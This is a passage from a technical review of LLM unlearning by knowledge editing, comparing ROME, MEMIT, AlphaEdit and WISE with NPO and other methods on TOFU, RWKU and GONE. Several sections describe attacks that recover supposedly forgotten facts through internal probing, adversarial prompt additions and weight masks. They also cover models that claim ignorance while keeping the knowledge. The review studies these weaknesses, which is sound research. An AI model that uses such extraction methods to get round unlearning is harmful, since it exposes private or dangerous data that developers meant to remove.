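A model that names Jane Austen when the question is reworded still has the fact, but if it refuses both versions, the fact may be gone or the refusal may cover more wordings. A low score on rephrased questions is even less informative for finetuned knowledge. On the 40 contract facts, Llama2-7B with GRACE answers every original question correctly, so it has forgotten nothing, yet it scores 0.22 on the rephrased versions. The finetuning had evidently tied the answers to the exact wording of the questions.

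### Refusal and removal

Li and colleagues favor refusals that refer to the question because they think an unlearned model should respond as it would to material it never saw. This is a good reason to prefer one output over another, but it doesn't settle how the model arrives at that output. A model that never read about Jane Austen and one that an editor has steered away from her name can both reply "I have no knowledge about the author", but the edited model's reply may be false. The participants were supposed to judge whether answers were honest, which depends on whether the model still has the knowledge, but they saw only the text. They also had to decide first whether the model had forgotten, which the appendix defines as "irreversible removal of specific factual associations". Nobody can establish that by reading an answer. Li and colleagues themselves remark in their review of earlier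 work that unlearning "often obscures rather than removes data".

Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) raise the same objection in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, where they call it problematic for a model to be able to describe how to make a bioweapon but merely refrain from doing so. They were criticizing training on human feedback, the usual way to make models decline such requests, but the objection applies to refusals from any source. They therefore recommended editing the weights directly, hoping to delete the information itself.

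How much this matters depends on what the developer wants to prevent. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, distinguish three levels of unlearning: the model stops expressing the knowledge, its internal representation of the knowledge weakens, or it becomes equivalent to a model retrained without the data. They consider the first level enough to stop a model from reproducing copyrighted text. For memorized personal data they require at least the second, because an attacker may know more about the model than its answers. *Editing as Unlearning* gives privacy law as the main reason for unlearning, so by this standard a refusal alone would not be enough. Shankar and colleagues also conclude that none of the three families of methods they review reaches the third level. One family includes localized model editing and another includes gradient ascent,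 so this conclusion applies to the study's baselines as well as to editing.

### What remains after ROME and MEMIT

Patil and colleagues tested their own recommendation by adapting existing editing methods to delete single facts from GPT-J and Llama-2. They counted a deletion as incomplete if the right answer appeared among a small number of candidates extracted from the model. With 20 candidates, they recovered 38% of the facts deleted with ROME when they could inspect the model's internal states, and 29% when they could only ask it questions. The intermediate layers often still contained traces of an answer that had disappeared from the output. A modified edit that also targeted these traces reduced the recovery rate from 38% to 2.4%, but it protected less well against extraction methods it was not designed for.

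Twenty candidates is a generous allowance when the answer is a country, for example, because a list of likely countries would sometimes include the right one by chance. In a later, stricter test, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, used ROME and MEMIT to replace true facts with false ones in three models. They then searched for a small set of weights, common to many edits, whose removal would make a model prefer the original answer again. They found one for each method and model, usually less than a tenth of the edited layer. Removing it reversed between 68% and 82% of edits not used in the search.

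That last detail matters most. The researchers could not have put the original answers back for facts they had not used, so those answers must have survived elsewhere in the model. Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress facts rather than overwrite them. In their account, the edit writes an unusually strong signal into the model, and the attention in later layers concentrates on it at the expense of the original fact, while the later MLPs process the original fact much as before. This fits badly with the key-value picture behind ROME, because if the model can retrieve a fact by several routes, changing one matrix blocks only one of them.

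### Superficial editing

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, found a related weakness they call superficial editing. An edited model gives the new answer to a plain question but returns to the old one when certain text precedes the question. AlphaEdit, one of the methods they tested, had nearly perfect scores on the usual editing measures with Llama3-8B, but the model still reverted to the old answer in 73% of cases with one type of context and 35% with another.

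Xie and colleagues kept only cases in which a model edited with ROME, MEMIT or a third method had already reverted, so these percentages don't estimate how often edits fail in general. The added text also contains the original answer, so the model may sometimes have copied it from the prompt rather than recalled it. The researchers traced the reversions to particular attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) in the later layers. These heads bring the original answer back into the computation. Switching them off in Llama3-8B after a ROME edit lowered the average probability of the original answer from 57% to 36%. This shows that the heads contribute to the reversions, but the same drop could occur if they were copying the answer from the prompt.

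Their unlearning experiment is more relevant to refusals. They used gradient ascent to make a small Llama model unlearn 50 subjects, one at a time, and picked out questions to which it now gave replies like "I do not have information". For 26 of the 50 subjects, they found at least one such question that the model still answered correctly under a manipulated prompt, 50 questions in all. Attention heads in later layers were again involved, and disabling their most relevant parts reduced the probability of the correct answer from 54% to 29%. The experiment shows that a model can reply that it has no information when the knowledge is still in the model. Because the questions were selected, it doesn't show how common this is, and it tested gradient ascent rather than an editor.

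### AlphaEdit and WISE

The most direct evidence on AlphaEdit comes from *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (Baser, Yeo and colleagues, November 2026). The study edited false facts into three models with five methods, then tried to recover the original answers by changing only the input, not the weights. It used 1,000 edited facts to develop a single addition to the input and tested it on 1,000 others. With this addition, the top prediction of the model edited with AlphaEdit matched that of the unedited model for 80% of the test facts on GPT2-XL, 82% on GPT-J and 85% on Llama3-8B. A version made of ordinary text, which anyone who knew it could type, worked for 43% to 52%.

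MEMIT's results were similar to AlphaEdit's, so AlphaEdit's projection, which protects other facts, does not seem to make the edited fact harder to recover. Baser and colleagues caution that recovering an answer does not prove the knowledge is intact in any particular internal representation. Their edits replaced one fact with another, whereas editing as unlearning installs a refusal, so the results may not carry over exactly. But AlphaEdit uses the same procedure for both kinds of target, and nothing in that procedure would erase the old answer more thoroughly when the new one is "I don't know".

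No study seems to have measured what remains after WISE, the method with the best refusals in the "Editing as Unlearning" study. Baser and colleagues left out methods of this type because an edit that never enters the original weights "raises no question about what the weights retain". WISE by design removes nothing from those weights, so the knowledge is still there, and the model uses it when it answers rephrased questions correctly.

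Li and colleagues did not test for internal traces of the knowledge. Their closest measure is the hit rate, which checks whether the correct tokens rank among the top 100. After the self-improvement pipeline, AlphaEdit's hit rate on the forget set is zero, but the model still produces about a sixth of the correct words in its answers, so the hit rate evidently misses knowledge that the model can express. It also covers only the final output, while Patil and colleagues found traces in earlier layers.

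They also did not test for relearning, in which a little further training brings the forgotten answers back. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) reports that edited knowledge survives later finetuning less well than knowledge from the original training, possibly because an edit is concentrated in one layer while the original knowledge is spread over several. When editing is used for unlearning, the refusal is the edited knowledge, and the fact to be forgotten comes from the original training. Finetuning the model for an unrelated purpose might therefore weaken the refusal and leave the fact in place.

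## Do later comparisons agree?

Later comparisons only partly support Li and colleagues. On pretrained knowledge, unmodified editors sometimes match NPO, a stronger unlearning method that their study did not include, and sometimes do clearly worse. On finetuned knowledge, they mostly do worse. The best editor also differs between studies, and AlphaEdit and WISE, the two that Li and colleagues recommend, often perform badly.

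### A stricter test of forgetting

Hossain and Kagal presented their study of the same idea at a 2025 conference workshop. They took a Llama-2-7B model finetuned on TOFU's 4,000 questions about 200 invented authors and used ROME, WISE and IKE to remove 400 of the questions (10%). That is ten times as many as in Li and colleagues' main test.

In-Context Knowledge Editing (IKE) puts worked examples before each question without changing the model's weights. Some examples state the new answer, some give it for a reworded question, and some show that a similar fact stays the same. The model then follows the examples, but anyone who can query it without them gets the old answer.

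Hossain and Kagal measure forgetting with TOFU's own test. The "truth ratio" compares the probabilities the model assigns to a correct answer and a wrong one. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test then compares the truth ratios on the forget set with those of a model never trained on the 400 facts. "Forget quality" is the p-value of this test. A value above 0.05 means the test found no significant difference, but it doesn't show that the two models are equivalent. "Model utility" is the harmonic mean of nine scores on the remaining authors, real authors and world facts, so a single very low score pulls it down sharply.

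The table shows some of their results. The last column gives Li and colleagues' combined score, calculated from the ROUGE values. "DPO" again means training on refusals.

| Method and target | Forget quality | Model utility | ROUGE, forget set | ROUGE, retain set | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained without the facts | 1 | 0.614 | 0.408 | 0.976 | 1.57 |
| ROME, "dummy" | 0.121 | 0.153 | 0.041 | 0.089 | 1.05 |
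| IKE, wrong answer | 0.249 | 0.473 | 0.424 | 0.290 | 0.87 |
| WISE, avoidant answer | below 0.001 | 0.612 | 0.986 | 0.982 | 1.00 |
| GD | below 0.001 | 0.589 | 0.002 | 0.466 | 1.46 |
| DPO | below 0.001 | 0.538 | 0.053 | 0.773 | 1.72 |

Only ROME with "dummy" and IKE with wrong answers pass the test. No unlearning baseline does, and Hossain and Kagal conclude that editing can surpass unlearning methods in quality of forgetting. But neither method produces a usable model. With ROME, the model loses nearly all the information it should have kept about other authors. With IKE, it reproduces less of the answers about those authors than of the answers it was supposed to remove.

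Among the baselines, GA, GD and KL raise the average truth ratio too high, to between 0.82 and 0.87, while DPO leaves it too low, at 0.55. The model that never saw the facts has a ratio of 0.67. ROUGE on the forget set can also be too low. The model trained without the facts still scores 0.41, presumably because its wrong guesses share wording with the correct answers, so a score near zero indicates that a model has been unlearned.

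The combined score does not capture this at all. It ranks DPO above the model trained without the facts, which is supposed to be the ideal. DPO wins easily on the combined score, as it did on the contract questions in Llama2-7B, but IKE has the best forget quality.

### The choice of target

Hossain and Kagal tried three targets: the single word "dummy", wrong answers, and avoidant answers. They chose "dummy" because Patil and colleagues had found it more effective with ROME than "I don't know". The wrong answers come from TOFU and keep the sentence pattern of the correct ones. GPT-4 wrote the avoidant answers, which acknowledge the topic and then change the subject. For example, one disclaims knowledge of an invented author's books and mentions *Pride and Prejudice* instead.

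The next table gives each editor's "reliability", the accuracy with which the model produces the new answer to an edited question.

| Target | ROME | WISE | IKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dummy" | 0.99 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Wrong answer | 0.05 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Avoidant answer | 0.09 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

ROME can install one short word 400 times, but installing 400 different sentences breaks the model, which then outputs gibberish. This fits Li and colleagues' results with query merging, where a shared refusal also helped ROME. WISE shows the opposite pattern. Part of its 0.61 for wrong answers may come from words that the wrong and correct answers share.

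The target seems to matter much less for a method that directly suppresses the old answer. In *ZeroUnlearn*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared an end-of-text marker, "I don't know." and "Hello." as targets for their own method. A user would notice the difference between a refusal and a greeting, but on one dataset of factual statements, the old answer kept an average probability of 0.4%, 1.0% and 0.2% respectively, and these differences are within the variation between runs.

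### The conflict over WISE

According to Hossain and Kagal, WISE's edits never affect generated text, because the model generates from the main memory and the edits are stored in the side memory. When they ask for the genre of an invented author, the model gives the correct genre regardless of the edit's target answer. Li and colleagues used the same toolkit, EasyEdit, but their WISE-edited models did generate new answers, such as a refusal to say who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*.

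The software is the more likely cause of the conflict. The design of WISE does not explain it, because the routing between its two memories does not limit edits to answers supplied to the model for scoring. Hossain and Kagal describe the problem as missing "support for editing generated outputs" and call WISE insufficient for most uses until someone adds it.

Hossain and Kagal's own results support the same explanation. With avoidant targets, WISE has a reliability of 0.88, yet the text the model generates still matches the old answers almost perfectly. This implies that reliability was measured by scoring a given answer, and that the edit works there but not in free generation. This remains an inference because they do not state which version of EasyEdit they used. Different settings are a less convincing explanation, since both studies mostly kept the defaults. The larger number of edits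 could cause more routing errors, but that alone would not explain why the edit works in scoring and fails in generation.

WISE's ROUGE on the retain set is 0.982 with all three targets, as would be expected if the edits never affected the model's output. But its ROUGE on the forget set varies between 0.965 and 0.986, so a few edits may have changed the output there.

The software problem also can't explain WISE's poor forget quality, although Hossain and Kagal suggest that it does. Forget quality is based on the truth ratio, which uses the likelihoods of given answers, and the avoidant edits worked in that mode. An edit can make an evasive reply the most likely one and still leave the old answer much more likely than the wrong alternatives. The poor forget quality is therefore evidence against WISE, whereas its ROUGE scores probably reflect the toolkit more than the method.

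### Unmodified editors against NPO

Three papers from 2026 compare editors with NPO on pretrained knowledge. The strongest results for editing come from Han and colleagues, who used RWKU, a benchmark of well-known real people. They removed one person at a time from a fresh copy of the model and averaged the results over 100 people. The forget questions include adversarial ones, and the neighbour questions cover closely related facts the model should keep. "Balance" in the table is the average of the neighbour score and 100 minus the forget score. EMMET is another editor that changes MLP weights, and CAE is Han and colleagues' own method.

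| Method | Forget, Llama3-8B (lower is better) | Neighbours, Llama3-8B | Balance, Llama3-8B | Balance, Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 79.6 | 90.7 | 55.6 | 55.9 |
| GA | 41.9 | 79.0 | 68.6 | 69.4 |
| NPO | 26.2 | 72.6 | 73.2 | 71.7 |
| MEMIT | 26.6 | 76.4 | 74.9 | 70.1 |
| EMMET | 29.0 | 79.9 | 75.4 | 69.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 58.1 | 84.1 | 63.0 | 58.5 |
| CAE | 15.9 | 72.2 | 78.1 | 72.4 |

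MEMIT and EMMET narrowly beat NPO on Llama3-8B but narrowly lose to it on Llama3.1-8B. AlphaEdit removes far too little, and on Llama3.1-8B it hardly improves on the unchanged model. These results reverse the ranking from Li and colleagues' main test, where AlphaEdit did well and MEMIT collapsed.

MEMIT has an easier task here, because each copy of the model loses only one person. AlphaEdit's weakness may come from its sample of preserved knowledge. Han and colleagues use 100,000 Wikipedia facts for their own method, while Li and colleagues cut the sample to 1,000. If AlphaEdit ran with the larger sample, its projection left fewer directions free for the edit. The people in RWKU are also famous enough that facts about them share many directions with Wikipedia text, so the projection may have protected the facts the edit was meant to remove. An experiment that varies only the sample size could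 settle this.

A second test with ten people includes a stronger version of NPO that adds adversarial training. Its best variant balances forgetting a person with keeping related facts better than MEMIT and CAE do on both models. On Llama3-8B it scores 75.0 on this balance, compared with 68.8 for MEMIT and 70.3 for CAE. On Llama3.1-8B the scores are 71.2, 67.0 and 67.9. Han and colleagues emphasize a different average, which also includes general ability and a privacy test. CAE ranks first on that average on Llama3.1-8B and second on Llama3-8B.

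The editing methods do much worse on *GONE*, a benchmark of linked facts (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026). For instance, a model that should forget that Einstein won the Nobel Prize should also fail on "Which physicist who developed relativity won a Nobel Prize?" but still know that Einstein was a physicist. The methods use only the direct question during unlearning. In the table, "forgotten" is one minus the ROUGE score on direct questions, and "kept" is the ROUGE score on unrelated facts about the same subject.

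| Method | Forgotten, Llama3-8B | Kept, Llama3-8B | Forgotten, Mistral-7B | Kept, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.07 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| NPO | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| DPO-based method | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| GD | 0.13 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.37 |
| WISE | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.22 |

NPO beats both editors on both counts in both models. The editors also fall behind on questions that require two or three steps, where NPO scores 0.41 on Llama3-8B, AlphaEdit 0.35 and WISE 0.23. WISE does better than NPO on inverse questions, which give the old answer and ask for the subject, scoring 0.45 against 0.21. Dahal and colleagues report that the editors seem to do better than the gradient-based methods on everyday knowledge, such as what an object is used for.

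There are reasons to be careful with these results. Dahal and colleagues searched for the best learning rate for each unlearning method but took the editors' other settings from earlier work. They also describe WISE as a blend of the original and edited weights with a single mixing ratio, whereas the published method switches between two memories. If they ran a blend, every question would pass through partly edited weights, which could explain why WISE loses so much on Mistral-7B. NPO also raises the score on the facts to be kept from 0.73 to 0.94, which is strange because unlearning should not teach a model anything.

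Lin and colleagues also tested the smaller Llama-3.2-3B on RWKU. They measured the average probability of the old answer, which started at about 39%. On the three levels of difficulty, AlphaEdit lowered it to 37.2%, 35.5% and 37.5%, and NPO on all weights lowered it to 35.9%, 35.6% and 37.7%. The two methods performed about equally, and both removed very little. AlphaEdit was far more effective on MCF, a dataset of short factual statements. With 1,000 facts to forget, it lowered the probability from 22.1% to 1.4%, while accuracy on neighbouring facts fell from 20.6% to 15.7%. NPO left the probability at 16% to 17% in a test with 50 facts.

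NPO thus looks strong in one paper and weak in another, even on the same benchmark. All three papers propose a new method, which gave the researchers little incentive to tune the competing methods well. In *ZeroUnlearn*, gradient ascent is the only dedicated unlearning method in the main comparison, and NPO appears in an appendix with experiments from the rebuttal stage of peer review. Because the editors are competitors too, this lack of incentive casts more doubt on each new method's lead than on the ranking of editors against NPO, although uneven tuning can also distort that ranking.

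### Unlearning methods built from editors

Consistency-aware editing (CAE) is based on the observation that separate edits about one person can conflict. Han and colleagues collect facts about the person from Wikidata, turn them into prompts and add reworded versions. They keep the prompts whose keys best represent the whole set; about 70 per person are enough. For each prompt, they then search for a change in the model's internal state that makes it output an expression of ignorance. A penalty keeps the resulting state close to the average of those for the earlier prompts. Finally, they write the changes into the weights with MEMIT's formula.

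When asked which nickname Jackie Chan acquired as a construction worker in Australia, the model edited with MEMIT invented "The Smiling Assassin", and the one edited with AlphaEdit invented "The Bodyguard". After CAE, the model said it could not find any information. Edited models can still answer some types of question correctly, though. MEMIT lowered Llama3-8B's score on simple questions from 0.72 to 0.16, but the score on multiple-choice questions rose slightly, from 0.76 to 0.82. CAE lowered the multiple-choice score to 0.30.

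Lin and colleagues change the geometry of the edit. AlphaEdit protects the keys of facts to be preserved, while ZeroUnlearn blocks the old outputs of the facts to be forgotten. Let $K_1$ again hold the keys to be edited, $V_1$ their new outputs and $K_0$ the preserved keys. The method computes the old outputs $V_{\text{old}} = WK_1$ and a projection $P$ that removes every direction they use, so that $V_{\text{old}}^{\top}P = 0$. It then replaces $W$ with $P\tilde{D}W$ and chooses $\tilde{D}$ to minimize

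$$\|P\tilde{D}WK_1 - V_1\|^2 + \|P\tilde{D}WK_0 - WK_0\|^2 + \|\tilde{D}W - W\|^2$$

The first term moves the forgotten facts to the new target, the second preserves other knowledge, and the third keeps the change small. Lin and colleagues give a closed-form solution. For any $\tilde{D}$, the edited matrix cannot produce an output that points in an old direction.

This restriction applies to all facts, including those that should stay. In the two-dimensional example, the old output was $(1,1)$, so every new output must lie on the line through the origin and $(1,-1)$. The output to be preserved, $(1,0)$, can then get no closer than $(0.5,-0.5)$, the same damage as with the unprojected update. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, and 50 forgotten facts block at most 50 of them. For larger forget sets, Lin and colleagues combine a penalty on the old directions with AlphaEdit's projection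 and optimise by gradient descent. With 1,000 MCF facts, this variant removes the last 1.4% that AlphaEdit leaves, but accuracy on neighbouring facts drops further, to 12.4%.

*UniErase* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different problem, which is that editing requires a definite new answer and no single word expresses having forgotten. The method adds a new token to the vocabulary and trains it so that the model continues with a refusal whenever the token appears. An edit with AlphaEdit's projection then makes this token the model's first output for each forget question. In a test with 400 TOFU facts on Llama-3.1-8B, UniErase had the highest forgetting score of nine methods, 79.4, and kept 98.7% of the original model's average score on retained knowledge and general tasks. The baseline with the best retention kept 93.0% and had a forgetting score of 58.4. The other eight methods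 all use finetuning, so the experiment does not show how much the new token adds to plain AlphaEdit.

### Does editing suit pretrained knowledge?

Han and colleagues' results fit Li and colleagues' suggestion that editing suits pretrained knowledge and the unlearning baselines suit finetuned knowledge. MEMIT and EMMET were close to NPO on the real people in RWKU, but the unlearning methods led on TOFU's invented authors. The summary score on TOFU, a harmonic mean of forgetting and retained ability, is 0.75 for training on refusals, 0.70 for GD and 0.68 for a variant of NPO, compared with 0.66 for AlphaEdit and MEMIT and 0.63 for EMMET. However, the two tests used different models, so they differ in more than the origin of the knowledge.

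GONE is evidence against one half of the suggestion, because its facts are pretrained and the editors still lose. *UniErase* is evidence against the other half, because a method built on AlphaEdit beat eight finetuning methods on finetuned knowledge. The decisive difference from plain AlphaEdit may be that Yu and colleagues include the authors to be kept, along with general knowledge, in the set that the projection protects. This makes it more plausible that AlphaEdit damaged the invented contracts because its Wikipedia sample did not cover them, rather than because the model stores finetuned knowledge differently.

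*KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest comparison, covering 13 models of 1 to 123 billion parameters and between 1 and 10,000 training examples. It compares AlphaEdit with ReLearn, an unlearning method, on questions from economics, physics, history and biology. AlphaEdit was more effective with little data, but it also tended to alter related facts and made the models less stable on unfamiliar and adversarial questions. ReLearn preserved more of the models' other abilities, but its changes often failed to spread beyond the target fact.

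These findings provide little evidence about unlearning itself. Luo and colleagues had both methods redirect the model to a new answer, such as a different year for the discovery of the DNA double helix, and counted the new answer as the knowledge to retain. They also changed only facts the models had already learned, with no comparison group of facts added by finetuning. A proper test would use comparable facts from pretraining and finetuning, with the same model, the same number of facts to forget and the same protection for the rest.
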